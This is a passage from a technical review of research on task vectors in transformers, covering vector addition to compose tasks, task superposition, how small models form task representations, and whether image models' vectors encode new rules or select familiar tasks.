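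Todd and colleagues suggest that the successes depend on these tasks dividing naturally into selecting a word from the list and transforming it. Separate mechanisms may handle the two steps, so a single vector can trigger both. Two transformations of the same word may be harder to combine. *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) tried this by adding a vector for antonyms to one for English-to-French translation, to make the model give the French antonym of an English word. The paper describes the sum as competitive with a vector optimised on ten examples of the combined task, though the optimised vector did better. However, these vectors were trained, whereas the model forms ordinary task vectors from demonstrations.

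### In-painting plus segmentation

Hojel and colleagues applied the same formula to their image-only model, MAE-VQGAN. In place of copying the first item, they subtracted the vectors for a task that copies the query image unchanged:

v(combined) = v(in-painting) + v(segmentation) − v(identity)

They calculated this at each position their search had chosen for all tasks together, and patched in the results. The query was a photograph with a black square over part of it, and the model had to produce a mask of the complete object. The masks had holes with the segmentation vectors alone and looked better with the combined vectors.

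Hojel and colleagues conclude that the two tasks can be composed, but they judged this by eye from example images and reported no score. They could have scored the masks, since the dataset includes the correct ones. They also ran no control with the wrong vectors, such as the low-light vectors in place of the in-painting ones. The control matters because, as they note elsewhere, the original model often leaves holes in its masks even when the photograph has no black square. Any change that filled in masks more completely could therefore look like successful in-painting.

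### Combining the attributes of objects

In *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) tested addition on many more tasks and included a control with wrong sums. They used IDEFICS-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. The images were computer-generated scenes of simple solid objects from the CLEVR dataset and photographs from GQA. Each basic CLEVR task concerned one attribute: shape, colour, material, size or position. Pairing them gave ten combined tasks. GQA had three single-attribute tasks and three pairs.

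For each task, the researchers ran the model on three demonstrations and a fixed dummy query, and recorded the last token's hidden state. They then added that state to the last token's state in a run with a real query and no demonstrations. For a combined task, they added either the state extracted from demonstrations of that task or the sum of the states for its parts. They did not subtract anything, so the sum counts whatever the states have in common more than once. The control, a sum of randomly chosen attribute vectors, has the same problem.

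The table gives the ten-pair average and selected results for IDEFICS-8B on CLEVR, then results for the four three-attribute tasks, which presumably used the same model.

| Attributes | Three demonstrations | Extracted vector | Sum of parts | Random sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, material | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Shape, colour | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Size, position | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
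| Size, material | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Average of all ten pairs | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Colour, size, material | – | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Shape, colour, size | – | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Shape, material, position | – | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Shape, colour, position | – | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

Colour and material gave the best result among the pairs. The sum scored 0.90, close to the 0.92 of ordinary prompting and well above the 0.72 of the extracted vector. The random sum scored only 0.22, so adding two arbitrary attribute vectors was not enough. For shape, colour and position, the sum scored 0.52, the extracted vector 0.77 and the random sum 0.37. The sum recovered less than 40% of the difference between the random sum and the extracted vector.

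Shi and colleagues suggest that attributes of the object itself combine better than position does, but the sum for shape, material and position slightly outperformed the extracted vector. Many of these differences are uncertain. On shape and colour, for example, the sum scored 0.76, with a reported spread of 0.34 over three random seeds.

The random sums are a stricter control than they might seem, because they draw on only five attributes. If the three attributes in each sum are all different, any two sums must share at least one. A random sum would then often contain part of the right answer, which may be why it reached 0.58 on one task.

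### Answer format and chance

The paper does not state a chance level. In its examples, a picture and the word "cube" get the answer "yes", and a picture and "red cube" get "no", which suggests that the model had to judge whether the description fitted the picture. Guessing would then score 0.50 if the two answers were equally common. Without demonstrations or a vector, the models mostly scored 0.00 on the tasks reported in the appendix. They must have failed to answer in the expected form, since they could generate only two tokens.

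Getting a model to answer "yes" or "no" at random would raise its accuracy from zero to about 0.5, so the scores of 0.52 for shape, colour and position and 0.49 for size and material may reflect guessing. The low scores for random sums don't rule out guessing, because wrong vectors may leave the model unable to answer in the right format. The 0.90 for colour and material is better evidence, but a model that always said "no" could score well if most descriptions did not fit, and Shi and colleagues do not report how often each answer was correct.

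### Weaker results in the other models

For LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, Shi and colleagues reported five CLEVR pairs and the three GQA pairs. These averages use the same pairs for all three models:

| Model and images | Three demonstrations | Extracted vector | Sum of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-8B, CLEVR | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, CLEVR | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
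| IDEFICS-8B, GQA | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, GQA | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, GQA | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

On CLEVR, Qwen2-VL's extracted vectors did better on average than the demonstrations, but its summed vectors scored only 0.18 to 0.25. The problem was therefore in the addition, not the task representation. With two demonstrations instead of three, the score for shape and colour rose from 0.18 to 0.50 for the summed vector and from 0.35 to 0.73 for the extracted vector. Shi and colleagues cite the two-demonstration result when they describe Qwen2-VL's additivity as moderate but stable.

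In LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, the sums did much better on GQA than on CLEVR. But only IDEFICS-8B had the random-sum control, which scored 0.26 on GQA, so the other two models' scores of around 0.60 to 0.65 could be only slightly better than guessing.

Cosine similarity to the extracted vector does not predict which sums work. In IDEFICS-8B, the sum's similarity on CLEVR was 0.74 to 0.83, depending on the layer. It was higher in LLaVA (0.86–0.90) and Qwen2-VL (0.85–0.90), where the sums mostly failed on the same dataset. Random sums in those two models reached 0.76 to 0.82, about as high as the correct sums in IDEFICS-8B.

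Two further analyses have a similar weakness. Shi and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time and found that seven of the ten heads most affected by the extracted vector were also among the ten most affected by the sum. Without the same measurement for a random sum, we can't tell whether these heads respond to almost any injected vector. The researchers also found that a word such as "red" had similar hidden states in single-attribute and combined prompts, with cosine similarities near 0.9, compared with about 0.3 for different words. We would expect this similarity whenever a word is repeated, so it does not show that the tasks' vectors add.

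### Combining spatial relations

In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu and colleagues combined vectors for "above", "below", "left of" and "right of" to represent diagonal relations. Each test was an analogy. The model received an image with two objects, such as a kettle and the cup above and to the left of it. It then had to name the object in the same position relative to a different object in a new image.

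The example pair determined how much of each vector to use. The researchers injected each relation vector v(t) in turn and recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct object y₁ when asked about x₁. They divided these probabilities by their total to obtain the weights:

w(t) = P(y₁ | x₁, v(t)) / Σₛ P(y₁ | x₁, v(s))

v(combined) = Σₜ w(t) v(t)

Suppose the probability of "cup" is 0.30 with the vector for "above", 0.25 with "left of", 0.03 with "below" and 0.02 with "right of". Dividing these invented figures by their sum, 0.60, gives weights of about 0.50, 0.42, 0.05 and 0.03. The combined vector is mostly a blend of "above" and "left of". The example image was not in the prompt for the new image, so it could affect the answer only through the four weights.

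On 1,000 such problems, the combined vectors scored 16.8% in OpenFlamingo and 45.1% in Qwen3-VL, compared with 8.1% and 28.7% for prompting with four demonstrations. The combined vectors were probably the fine-tuned ones, which were trained on correct answers, since Qwen3-VL's extracted vectors had scored only 23.3% on the simpler relations with new objects.

The comparison also lacks a test of each relation vector alone. If the images had one object at each diagonal position, two of them would be above the central object. When the answer was above and to the left, a model using only the "above" vector and guessing between those two would be right 50% of the time, slightly better than the 45.1% for the combined vectors. OpenFlamingo's 16.8% is below the 20% expected from naming one of five other objects at random.

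Fu and colleagues mention that fixed weights, such as half "above" and half "right of", might work even better, but they did not use them because they wanted the model to infer the relation from an example. Fixed weights would be a more informative test of additivity, since they would show whether a sum chosen in advance produces the expected relation.

### A composed task or a mixture of two?

Adding two vectors could also make a model choose between the two tasks. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) found something similar, which they call task superposition, when they gave language models demonstrations of several tasks in one prompt. In one example, they gave Llama-3 70B addition problems with the answers in digits, English, French or Spanish. For a new problem, the model assigned the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11.

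A model can do this without being trained on mixed prompts. Xiong and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2, with about 86 million parameters, to copy one character from a string of eight. Each training prompt demonstrated copying from only one position. When they put equal numbers of demonstrations for the second and sixth characters in one prompt, the model gave each answer a probability of about one half.

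They also tested whether task vectors could produce the same effect. They extracted vectors from Llama-3 8B for copying the first or second of two numbers, and patched in a weighted average:

V(λ) = λ V(first) + (1 − λ) V(second)

As λ changed, probability moved from one number to the other, and for some values both had a substantial share. Averaging the vectors for translating a number into German and into Italian gave similar results. The two correct translations were usually the most likely answers, though much of the probability went to irrelevant outputs. Mixed demonstrations produced less irrelevant output than averaged vectors, so averaging explains only part of what happens in a mixed prompt. The mixture also rarely lasts beyond the first token, after which the model tends to continue with the answer to a single task.

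These averages gave mixtures, whereas Todd and colleagues' calculations gave new tasks. If their calculated vector had only mixed the tasks it came from, GPT-J would have answered "Rome" or "France". None of those tasks has "Paris" as its answer, so the score of 0.60 on capitals is good evidence of composition. The difference may depend on whether the tasks can be done together. No single answer can copy both the first number and the second, but one answer can name the capital of the last item, because choosing the item specifies the input and naming its capital specifies what to do with it.

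Fu and colleagues' result fits either account. A mixture of "above" and "left of" would split half its probability between the two upper objects and half between the two on the left. The object above and to the left belongs to both pairs, so it would receive 50%, compared with 25% for each of the other two. The model would give the correct answer without representing the diagonal relation.

A mixture could also explain much of Shi and colleagues' accuracy if the answers were "yes" or "no". For "red cube", a mixture would be right whenever the picture matched both attributes or neither, and about half the time when it matched only the colour or only the shape. If these four cases were equally common, its accuracy would be 0.75. Among the ten CLEVR pairs in IDEFICS-8B, only the sum for colour and material clearly exceeded 0.75. A separate score for pictures that match just one attribute would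 distinguish the two explanations, because a composed task would give "no" for every red sphere or blue cube, while a mixture would do so only about half the time.

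## Why would a transformer compress a task into a vector?

When researchers train a small transformer from scratch on artificial data, they know exactly which tasks it was trained on and what the best possible answer to a prompt would be. They cannot know either for a large language model. Experiments with these small models suggest that compressing a task into a vector helps when recognising the task makes prediction easier and there are few enough training tasks to store. But researchers have found no such vector in some of the models that solve their tasks, and a single vector may be unable to represent some rules.

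### When a vector forms

In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Liu Yang and four colleagues trained small transformers on linear regression. Each task was a set of six weights w, and the answer to an input x of six numbers was the weighted sum y = w·x. The weights changed with every prompt, so the model had to infer them from up to 63 examples. The main model had three layers and hidden states of 64 numbers.

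With 50 prompts per task, patching the vector into runs without examples gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random prediction. Ordinary prompting did slightly better than the vector. With only one prompt per task, the vector did no better than random prediction. The weights can take any value, so two tasks can be almost identical, and a single prompt may not distinguish them.

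Whether a vector formed depended on the format of the prompt. One formed when inputs and answers alternated directly after a placeholder token, with the task information at the answers. When the researchers put a separate token between each input and its answer, like Hendel and colleagues' arrow, none of four extraction methods recovered the task. Yang and colleagues suggest that a language model has learned from ordinary text what an arrow means and can use it as a place to summarise the task. In their small models, the extra token had no such meaning. If they are right, the position of a task vector depends on the training data as well as the architecture.

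Larger models did not always form clearer vectors. The three-layer model's vector was in the second layer, but in models with five or six layers no single layer reliably held the task. Wider hidden states also weakened the vector on regression. The researchers suggest that a larger model can calculate the least-squares solution, the standard best fit, directly from the examples, without first storing the task. But wider hidden states made the vector clearer when the rule was (ax + b) mod 1,000 and there were only nine combinations of a and b.

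Restricting attention also helped task vectors form. When each token could attend only to the last three, five or seven tokens, the vectors became more stable, although predictions from ordinary prompts got slightly worse. Without full attention, later tokens cannot attend directly to the early examples, so the model has to carry forward what it has inferred from them.

In models with eight layers, vectors from ordinary training were almost useless. Yang and colleagues then added a second term to the training loss:

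loss = error with the examples + error with only the query and the vector

This made vectors from a middle or late layer work nearly as well as the examples. Accuracy with the examples in the prompt stayed about the same, so these models could learn in context about as well without a usable task vector as with one. The vectors helped with some unfamiliar prompts, such as those where the rule changed partway through, but they did not help the regression model when the researchers scaled up the inputs and weights.

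### Separate tasks, separate rules

*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies when recognising a task helps, using a regression problem in which the advantage can be calculated. Each input has 16 numbers, but only four affect the answer. These four are one of four non-overlapping groups, and the prompt does not include a label for the group. A model that recognises the group has only four weights to estimate, so its error can approach zero after four examples instead of the 16 it might otherwise need.

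Early in training, the hidden states for the four groups overlapped after layer 5 of the 12-layer transformer, and the model's errors resembled those of a regression on all 16 inputs. Then the states for one group separated from the rest, and the model began to use a four-input regression for that group. Later, the states for all four groups separated, and the model used a four-input regression for each.

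Han and colleagues call the separation "task encoding" and the use of a task-specific rule "task decoding", which correspond to G and F in the two-stage account. They emerged together, perhaps because separate states change nothing until later layers respond to them, and a task-specific rule doesn't help until the model can identify the task.

The researchers tested this by replacing the state after layer 5 with a chosen group's average. While three of the groups still overlapped, swapping their averages did little harm, but swapping them with the separated group's average raised the error sharply. By the end of training, the correct group's average improved predictions, and any other group's average made them much worse.

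Transformers do not always represent different tasks separately. Han and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of four kinds of regression. It learned three of them well, but its hidden states for those three overlapped heavily, and removing attention heads showed that the three relied on many of the same heads. A model gains little by distinguishing tasks that it can solve with the same method.

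To look for the same pattern in language models, Han and colleagues defined a score called task decodability. They collected 100 hidden states for each task, found the ten nearest neighbours of each state, and predicted its task by majority vote among those neighbours. The score is the share of correct predictions. Six of the tasks asked for the first word of a certain type in a sentence, such as the first noun, and six applied a logical operation, such as AND or XOR, to binary numbers.

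In Llama-3.1-8B, tasks with higher scores generally had higher accuracy. Patching in the average state for the correct task raised accuracy by up to about 14% on well-separated tasks, but only about 2% on overlapping ones. The correlation also appeared in larger models and in the Gemma-2 family. It could have another cause, since a task that is common in the training text may be both easier to recognise and easier to perform. Fine-tuning different layers gives stronger evidence:

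| Change to Llama-3.1-8B | Word types: decodability | Word types: accuracy | Binary: decodability | Binary: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| Fine-tuning the first ten layers | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last ten layers | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Prompting | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Fine-tuning the early layers improved both measures, as the encoder-decoder account predicts. But fine-tuning the last ten layers more than doubled accuracy on binary numbers while decodability, which the researchers measured in earlier layers, stayed at 0.43. On word types, a prompt designed to give a stronger signal of the task raised decodability to 0.97 but accuracy only to 34.4%. A model can therefore recognise a task and still perform it badly, so decodability predicts accuracy only to the extent that recognition limits the model.

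### A mixture of familiar tasks

After one or two examples, several tasks may still be plausible. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, describe what the hidden state contains at that point. They trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of tasks, such as rolls of three differently biased dice. They define the task vector θₖ as the average hidden state late in sequences from task k, minus the average over all tasks. After t tokens, the hidden state in a middle layer is approximately

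h(t) ≈ μ(t) + Σₖ βₖ(t) θₖ + ν(sₜ)

βₖ(t) ≈ P(task k | s₁, …, sₜ)

Here μ(t) is the general average and ν(sₜ) represents the latest token. The weights βₖ sum to 1 and approximate the posterior probability of each task given the tokens so far. The state is therefore a mixture of task vectors that shifts towards one of them as evidence accumulates.

In these experiments, once the task and the latest token are known, the earlier tokens add no information about the next one. A model that has learned the possible tasks can make the best prediction from the latest token and the posterior over tasks, so it can compress the earlier tokens into that posterior and discard everything else.

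Here is an invented example with two dice. Die A shows a six half the time and die B one time in ten, and both were equally common in training. Suppose the task part of the hidden state is a single number, 4 for die A and −4 for die B. If the first roll is not a six, the probability of die A falls from 0.50 to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.36

The number in the hidden state is then 0.36 × 4 + 0.64 × (−4), or about −1.1. Two sixes in a row move it most of the way to die A:

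| Rolls so far | Probability of die A | Task part of the state | Predicted chance of a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Not six | 0.36 | −1.1 | 0.24 |
| Not six, six | 0.74 | 1.9 | 0.39 |
| Not six, six, six | 0.93 | 3.5 | 0.47 |

Patching in −4 after the last roll would lower the predicted chance of a six to 0.10, even though the sixes would still be in the sequence. Patching in 0 would make it 0.30, halfway between the two dice's chances of a six. Xiong and colleagues' averaged vectors similarly divided the probability between two answers.

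In the real models, the mixture formula explained nearly all the variation in hidden states in most layers, and the weights closely followed the calculated posterior. Yan and colleagues also replaced the weights with random ones and compared the model's output with the prediction for that mixture. The replacement reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice, and from 0.23 to 0.06 for sequences in which each token depends on the one before. When they assigned the vectors to the wrong tasks, the divergence stayed between 0.14 and 0.20, so each vector has to represent its own task.

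The formula worked less well near the output, explaining only 52–60% of the variation in the last two layers of one model. Its accuracy also depended on the data. In another experiment, the sequences contained hidden strings of matched brackets, where the next bracket could depend on a much earlier one. At some points, the hidden string and its last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the hidden state. The model kept track of the entire bracket history, and the usual definition of a task vector no longer applied.

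### Tasks outside the training set

Suppose someone now rolls a die that shows a six 80% of the time. A model that only mixes the predictions for dice A and B can never give a six a probability above 0.50, however long the sequence. To do better, it has to use the frequencies in the sequence itself.

Yan and colleagues found that one model can do both. Three common tasks made up 90% of the training data, and a varying number of rare tasks shared the rest. With few rare tasks, the model treated new sequences as mixtures of familiar tasks. With many rare tasks, its predictions on new tasks came closer to those based on the sequence's own statistics, and its hidden states for new tasks were almost at right angles to the space containing the common task vectors.

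Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles, so the geometry alone is weak evidence. The researchers therefore removed parts of the hidden state and measured the damage as a share of what the model normally gained from the context. At 100%, the model lost the entire gain, and above 100% it did worse than with no context.

| Data | Task-vector space removed: common tasks | Task-vector space removed: new tasks | Second space removed: common tasks | Second space removed: new tasks |
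|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Token sequences | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

They found the second space by searching for directions that affected the rare tasks, so some effect on new tasks was to be expected. The lack of damage to common tasks is more informative because it shows that the two ways of predicting use largely separate parts of the hidden state.

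There is also a mathematical reason for a model's states to leave the task-vector space. Three task vectors that average to zero span at most two dimensions, but the probabilities of a six-sided die can vary in five independent ways. Yan and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a model whose states stay close to the task-vector space cannot predict accurately for a family of tasks with many more degrees of freedom than the task vectors have. The proof does not require the second space to be at right angles to the first.

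They saw a similar pattern in pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 of Todd and colleagues' word tasks. As demonstrations accumulated, the hidden states moved towards the vector for the task. When they altered the inputs or answers in unnatural ways, the states stayed nearly at right angles to the familiar task vectors. Of the 12 models, only Gemma-3-4B differed. They did not intervene on the pretrained models, so the results do not show that these models use the two spaces as the small ones do.

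### A circuit for recognising tasks

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traced how a two-layer transformer builds such a vector. The data came from Markov chains, in which a table gives the probability of moving from each state to every other. Each chain had ten states, and every training sequence came from one of K fixed tables.

The model can predict the next state in two ways. An induction head averages what followed earlier occurrences of the current state, which works even for a new table. What Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head identifies which of the stored tables produced the sequence:

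φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ)

The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors into the task vector φ. The last multilayer perceptron then combines φ with the current state sₙ to make the prediction ψ.

To test this, the researchers took φ from a sequence generated by table B and patched it into a run on a sequence from table A. The model then used table B to predict what would follow the current state in the sequence from A. In an induction head, the second attention layer outputs a forecast for one current state, so patching that output would transfer only that forecast. Patching φ transferred a rule that the model could apply to a different current state. A separate analysis found that φ encoded the probabilities of the stored tables better than the transition statistics themselves, which agrees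 with Yan and colleagues' account.

The circuit the model used depended on how many tables it had trained on. Below about 94 tables, it learned to recognise them. Between 94 and an estimated 7,000, it first formed an induction head but eventually switched to recognition. Recognising a table takes a shorter sequence than estimating the whole table, so recognition gives a lower training loss if the model can store all the tables. Extrapolation suggests that the model would keep the induction head above 7,000.

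The lower threshold seems to depend on how quickly the circuits form relative to each other during training. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. The upper threshold probably depends on how many tables the later layers can store and retrieve. But Yan and colleagues attribute the shift in their models to the amount of data per task, because wider models only delayed it. The two studies may describe different thresholds.

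A task vector can also describe a new task if the vector is large enough and the training tasks are varied enough. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model with no induction head and gave its task vector φ about 100 numbers, one for each entry in a table. When the training set was varied enough, this model predicted new chains about as well as the best general method. When there were few training tables, the model memorised them, even with a vector of the same size.

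### What one vector cannot represent

Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector acts like a single demonstration that combines the original ones. They studied simplified transformers with linear attention, which omits the step that turns attention scores into proportions. The models learned rules of the form y = Wx, where x and y are vectors and W is a matrix. Each demonstration had an input, an arrow and an output.

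They prove that the training loss has critical points, where its slope is zero, at which the first layer writes a weighted sum of the demonstrations at each arrow. This does not prove that training always ends there, although small trained models showed the predicted pattern. If the columns of X and Y are the demonstration inputs and outputs, and β contains the weights, the task vector holds Xβ and Yβ. A model given only this vector estimates the rule as

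Ŵ ∝ (Yβ)(Xβ)ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs lie on a single line. It therefore cannot represent most rules that work in both directions. Suppose W turns x into y and y back into x. Both are outputs of W, so they lie on the same line and y = cx for some number c. Applying W again gives x = c²x, so c must be 1 or −1, which means W can only copy x or reverse its sign.

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B by mixing both directions of a task in one prompt, such as changing lowercase letters to uppercase and uppercase to lowercase. Each prompt had ten demonstrations.

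| Task | One direction: prompting | One direction: vector | Both directions: prompting | Both directions: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present and "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular and plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English and Italian | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| English and French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
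| Copying letters | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The letter task gives the clearest result. The model scored perfectly with demonstrations, but with the vector it often gave the right letter in the wrong case. Copying worked, as predicted, and so did antonyms, which Dong and colleagues treat as a reversal of sign. The French result is weaker evidence because ordinary prompting also did badly when both directions were in the prompt.

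However, the proof cannot apply literally to a language model. A rank-one matrix would put every capital city on the same line, so it could not represent the country-to-capital task either, yet task vectors work well on that task. The model's weights must therefore supply much of the mapping. The Bayesian account suggests another explanation for the failures. If the prompt supports both directions equally, the vector may mix two familiar tasks without specifying which one applies to the query, which would also produce accuracy near 50% on letters.

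If relying on a single vector limits accuracy, using several should raise it. Dong and colleagues gave Llama-13B prompts with four demonstrations and replaced the state at every arrow with a different task vector. Accuracy on the two-way tasks rose slightly, to 72.5%, from 70.4% with one vector at the final arrow. With no vector, it was 67.2%.

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a hidden state carries the task in Llama-3-8B, using prompts about several factual relations. Patching a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, restored 78.8% of the accuracy lost when the prompt was corrupted, and patching the remaining dimensions restored none. The task information was compact but spanned many directions. A single hidden state can still hold all of it, because a vector can vary in many dimensions.

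The linear theory also leaves open why the vectors form. In Dong and colleagues' models, adding arrow tokens did not improve predictions. They prove that the summaries become useful if training randomly removes tokens, because a summary can then replace a missing demonstration. But Yang and colleagues found no task information at the arrows in their small models. Those models used standard attention and could attend only to earlier tokens, while the linear models could attend in both directions. The proof may therefore not explain vectors in ordinary transformers.

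### Assumptions that may fail for images

These accounts come from sequences of numbers, symbols or words. How they apply to an image model such as MAE-VQGAN is therefore an inference.

Most of the small models process tokens in order and predict one at a time, so evidence about a task can accumulate at a single position. MAE-VQGAN has no position that must pass on a summary of that evidence.

The Bayesian formula also assumes that the task and the latest token are enough to make the next prediction. In segmentation, whether a patch belongs to the object can depend on patches all over the image. The bracket experiment shows that in such cases hidden states may contain much more than a task and a token. An image model could still encode the task compactly if its later layers can retrieve details of the query through attention.

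The rank-one limit assumes one vector at one token. If several tokens hold different combinations of the demonstrations, the estimated rule becomes

Ŵ ∝ Σᵢ (Yβᵢ)(Xβᵢ)ᵀ

The rank of this sum can be as high as the number of different combinations. Hojel and colleagues patched activations at many tokens, so Dong and colleagues' proof does not rule out a more complex rule in their experiments. But copies of the same vector would not raise the rank.

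The encoder-decoder account depends less on the order or number of tokens, but it assumes that different tasks need different rules. If MAE-VQGAN uses one rule for all three restoration tasks, the hidden states for those tasks might overlap once colour differences are controlled for, while the segmentation states should remain separate.

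## Does a visual task vector hold a new rule or select a familiar task?

A task vector could either describe a rule in enough detail for the later layers to carry it out, or only select a task that the model already knows from training. Nobody appears to have shown that a vector can hold a new rule in a model that handles images. Image-only models often respond to an unfamiliar prompt by performing a familiar task. Some vision-language models can learn invented labels from demonstrations, but the one reported attempt to put such a mapping into a vector used a model that had not learned the mapping.

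### Recognising a task and learning one

Given film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", a language model can recognise the task as sentiment classification, which it learned in training. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) call this task recognition in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They distinguish it from task learning, in which the model infers from the demonstrations a mapping it did not acquire in training.

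To separate the two, they tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets. They wrote each prompt in three versions:

| Version | Labels in the demonstrations | Ability it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | correct | both |
| Random | drawn at random from the real labels | recognition |
| Abstract | arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, one for each class | learning |

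With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same regardless of model size or number of demonstrations, but it was above chance even in the smallest models, by about ten percentage points in the smallest GPT-3. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) later found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

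The boundary between task recognition and task learning is not sharp. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones only has to learn that "0" stands for one of them, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may be an advanced form of recognition. They also define recognition as independent of which input goes with which label. That works for sentiment, but antonym and synonym prompts both pair words with words, so a model that knows both tasks still needs the correct pairs to tell them apart. A model can therefore rely on the pairs without learning anything new.

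### Why a patch on a familiar task is not enough

If a vector from country-to-capital prompts makes a model answer "Tokyo" for Japan, the vector might describe the relation between countries and capitals, or it might work like an entry number in a list of known tasks. The output doesn't show which, because the capitals are stored in the model's weights either way. Conflict tests and transfer from text to images can't distinguish the two possibilities either when every task is familiar. MAE-VQGAN's four image tasks were probably familiar, since the figures it was trained on would have included masks and restored photographs.

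A better test would use a mapping that cannot have been in the training data. For example, one set of prompts could label cats "blorp" and aeroplanes "dax", and another could swap the names. If the model learned both versions from demonstrations, the experimenter would extract a vector from each and patch each vector into a run with a picture of a cat and no demonstrations. If the answer changed from "blorp" to "dax" along with the vector, the vector would have to carry the assignment. Swapping the names rules out that the model just prefers one of them for cats.

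A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model might store the assignments at the label tokens, as LLaMA-7B seemed to do for the string-length rule. A vector taken from the last token would then miss them. Small transformers also used a different part of the hidden state for new tasks than for familiar ones.

### Unfamiliar encodings in image models

A prompt can also present a familiar task in an unfamiliar form. In depth estimation, a model produces a picture showing how far each point is from the camera, usually in shades of grey. In *Beyond Model Size*, Khatri, Landgraf and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations with a blue-to-red scale instead. They tested MAE-VQGAN, LVM with seven billion parameters, two sizes of DeLVM, and TinyVICL, a one-million-parameter model they had trained on seven image tasks.

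In the examples they show, most of the models produced something like a segmentation, and only MAE-VQGAN roughly followed the colour scale. Its error was 0.50, slightly better than the 0.52 from returning the photograph unchanged. The other models' errors were between 0.53 and 0.55. Errors fell when the researchers switched to grey scales:

| Depth scale in the demonstrations | LVM, error | TinyVICL, error |
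|---|---|---|
| Blue to red | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Light to dark | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Dark to light | 0.33 | 0.26 |

Errors on colour and grey scales are not strictly comparable, and the grey scales have no copying baseline. Edge detection gives a cleaner comparison because both versions are black and white. LVM had learned to draw black edges on a white background. It scored 23.0 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall, when the demonstrations used that style, and 7.5 when they used a different one.

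Khatri and colleagues conclude that these models use the demonstrations mainly to choose among outputs they learned in training. For example, when they gave TinyVICL a white mask of a ship as the demonstration, it drew edges, which was one of its training tasks. But the prompts had only one or two demonstrations, and the researchers examined outputs rather than activations. Their evidence is weakest for MAE-VQGAN, the one image-only model in which researchers have found task vectors. It partly followed the new scale, though the scale may not have been new to it, because coloured depth maps are common in computer-vision papers.

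The study also shows that standard error measures do not always reveal whether a model follows a rule. In colourisation, returning the grey photograph unchanged gave a squared error of 0.009, while LVM coloured the picture sensibly but had an error of 0.018 because its visual tokens blur fine detail. A test of whether a vector holds a new rule would need a measure that separates following the rule from reproducing the picture.

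### Task information that SegGPT does not act on

SegGPT is a segmentation model whose developers randomised the label colours during training to make it rely on its demonstrations. In *What You Show Is Not What You Get*, Xiao Hu and Ilia Sucholutsky gave it demonstrations in which white marked one part of an object, such as a person's face, and black covered everything else. On a new photograph, SegGPT sometimes coloured the whole person white. They counted 1,085 of 3,313 predictions as spreading, meaning that the prediction covered at least half of the requested part and at least a quarter of the rest of the object.

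To test whether SegGPT does this because it cannot distinguish the part from the rest of the object, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on hidden states from the last layer. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.926 over the 1,085 cases. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random patch of the part above a random patch of the rest, so guessing gives 0.5.

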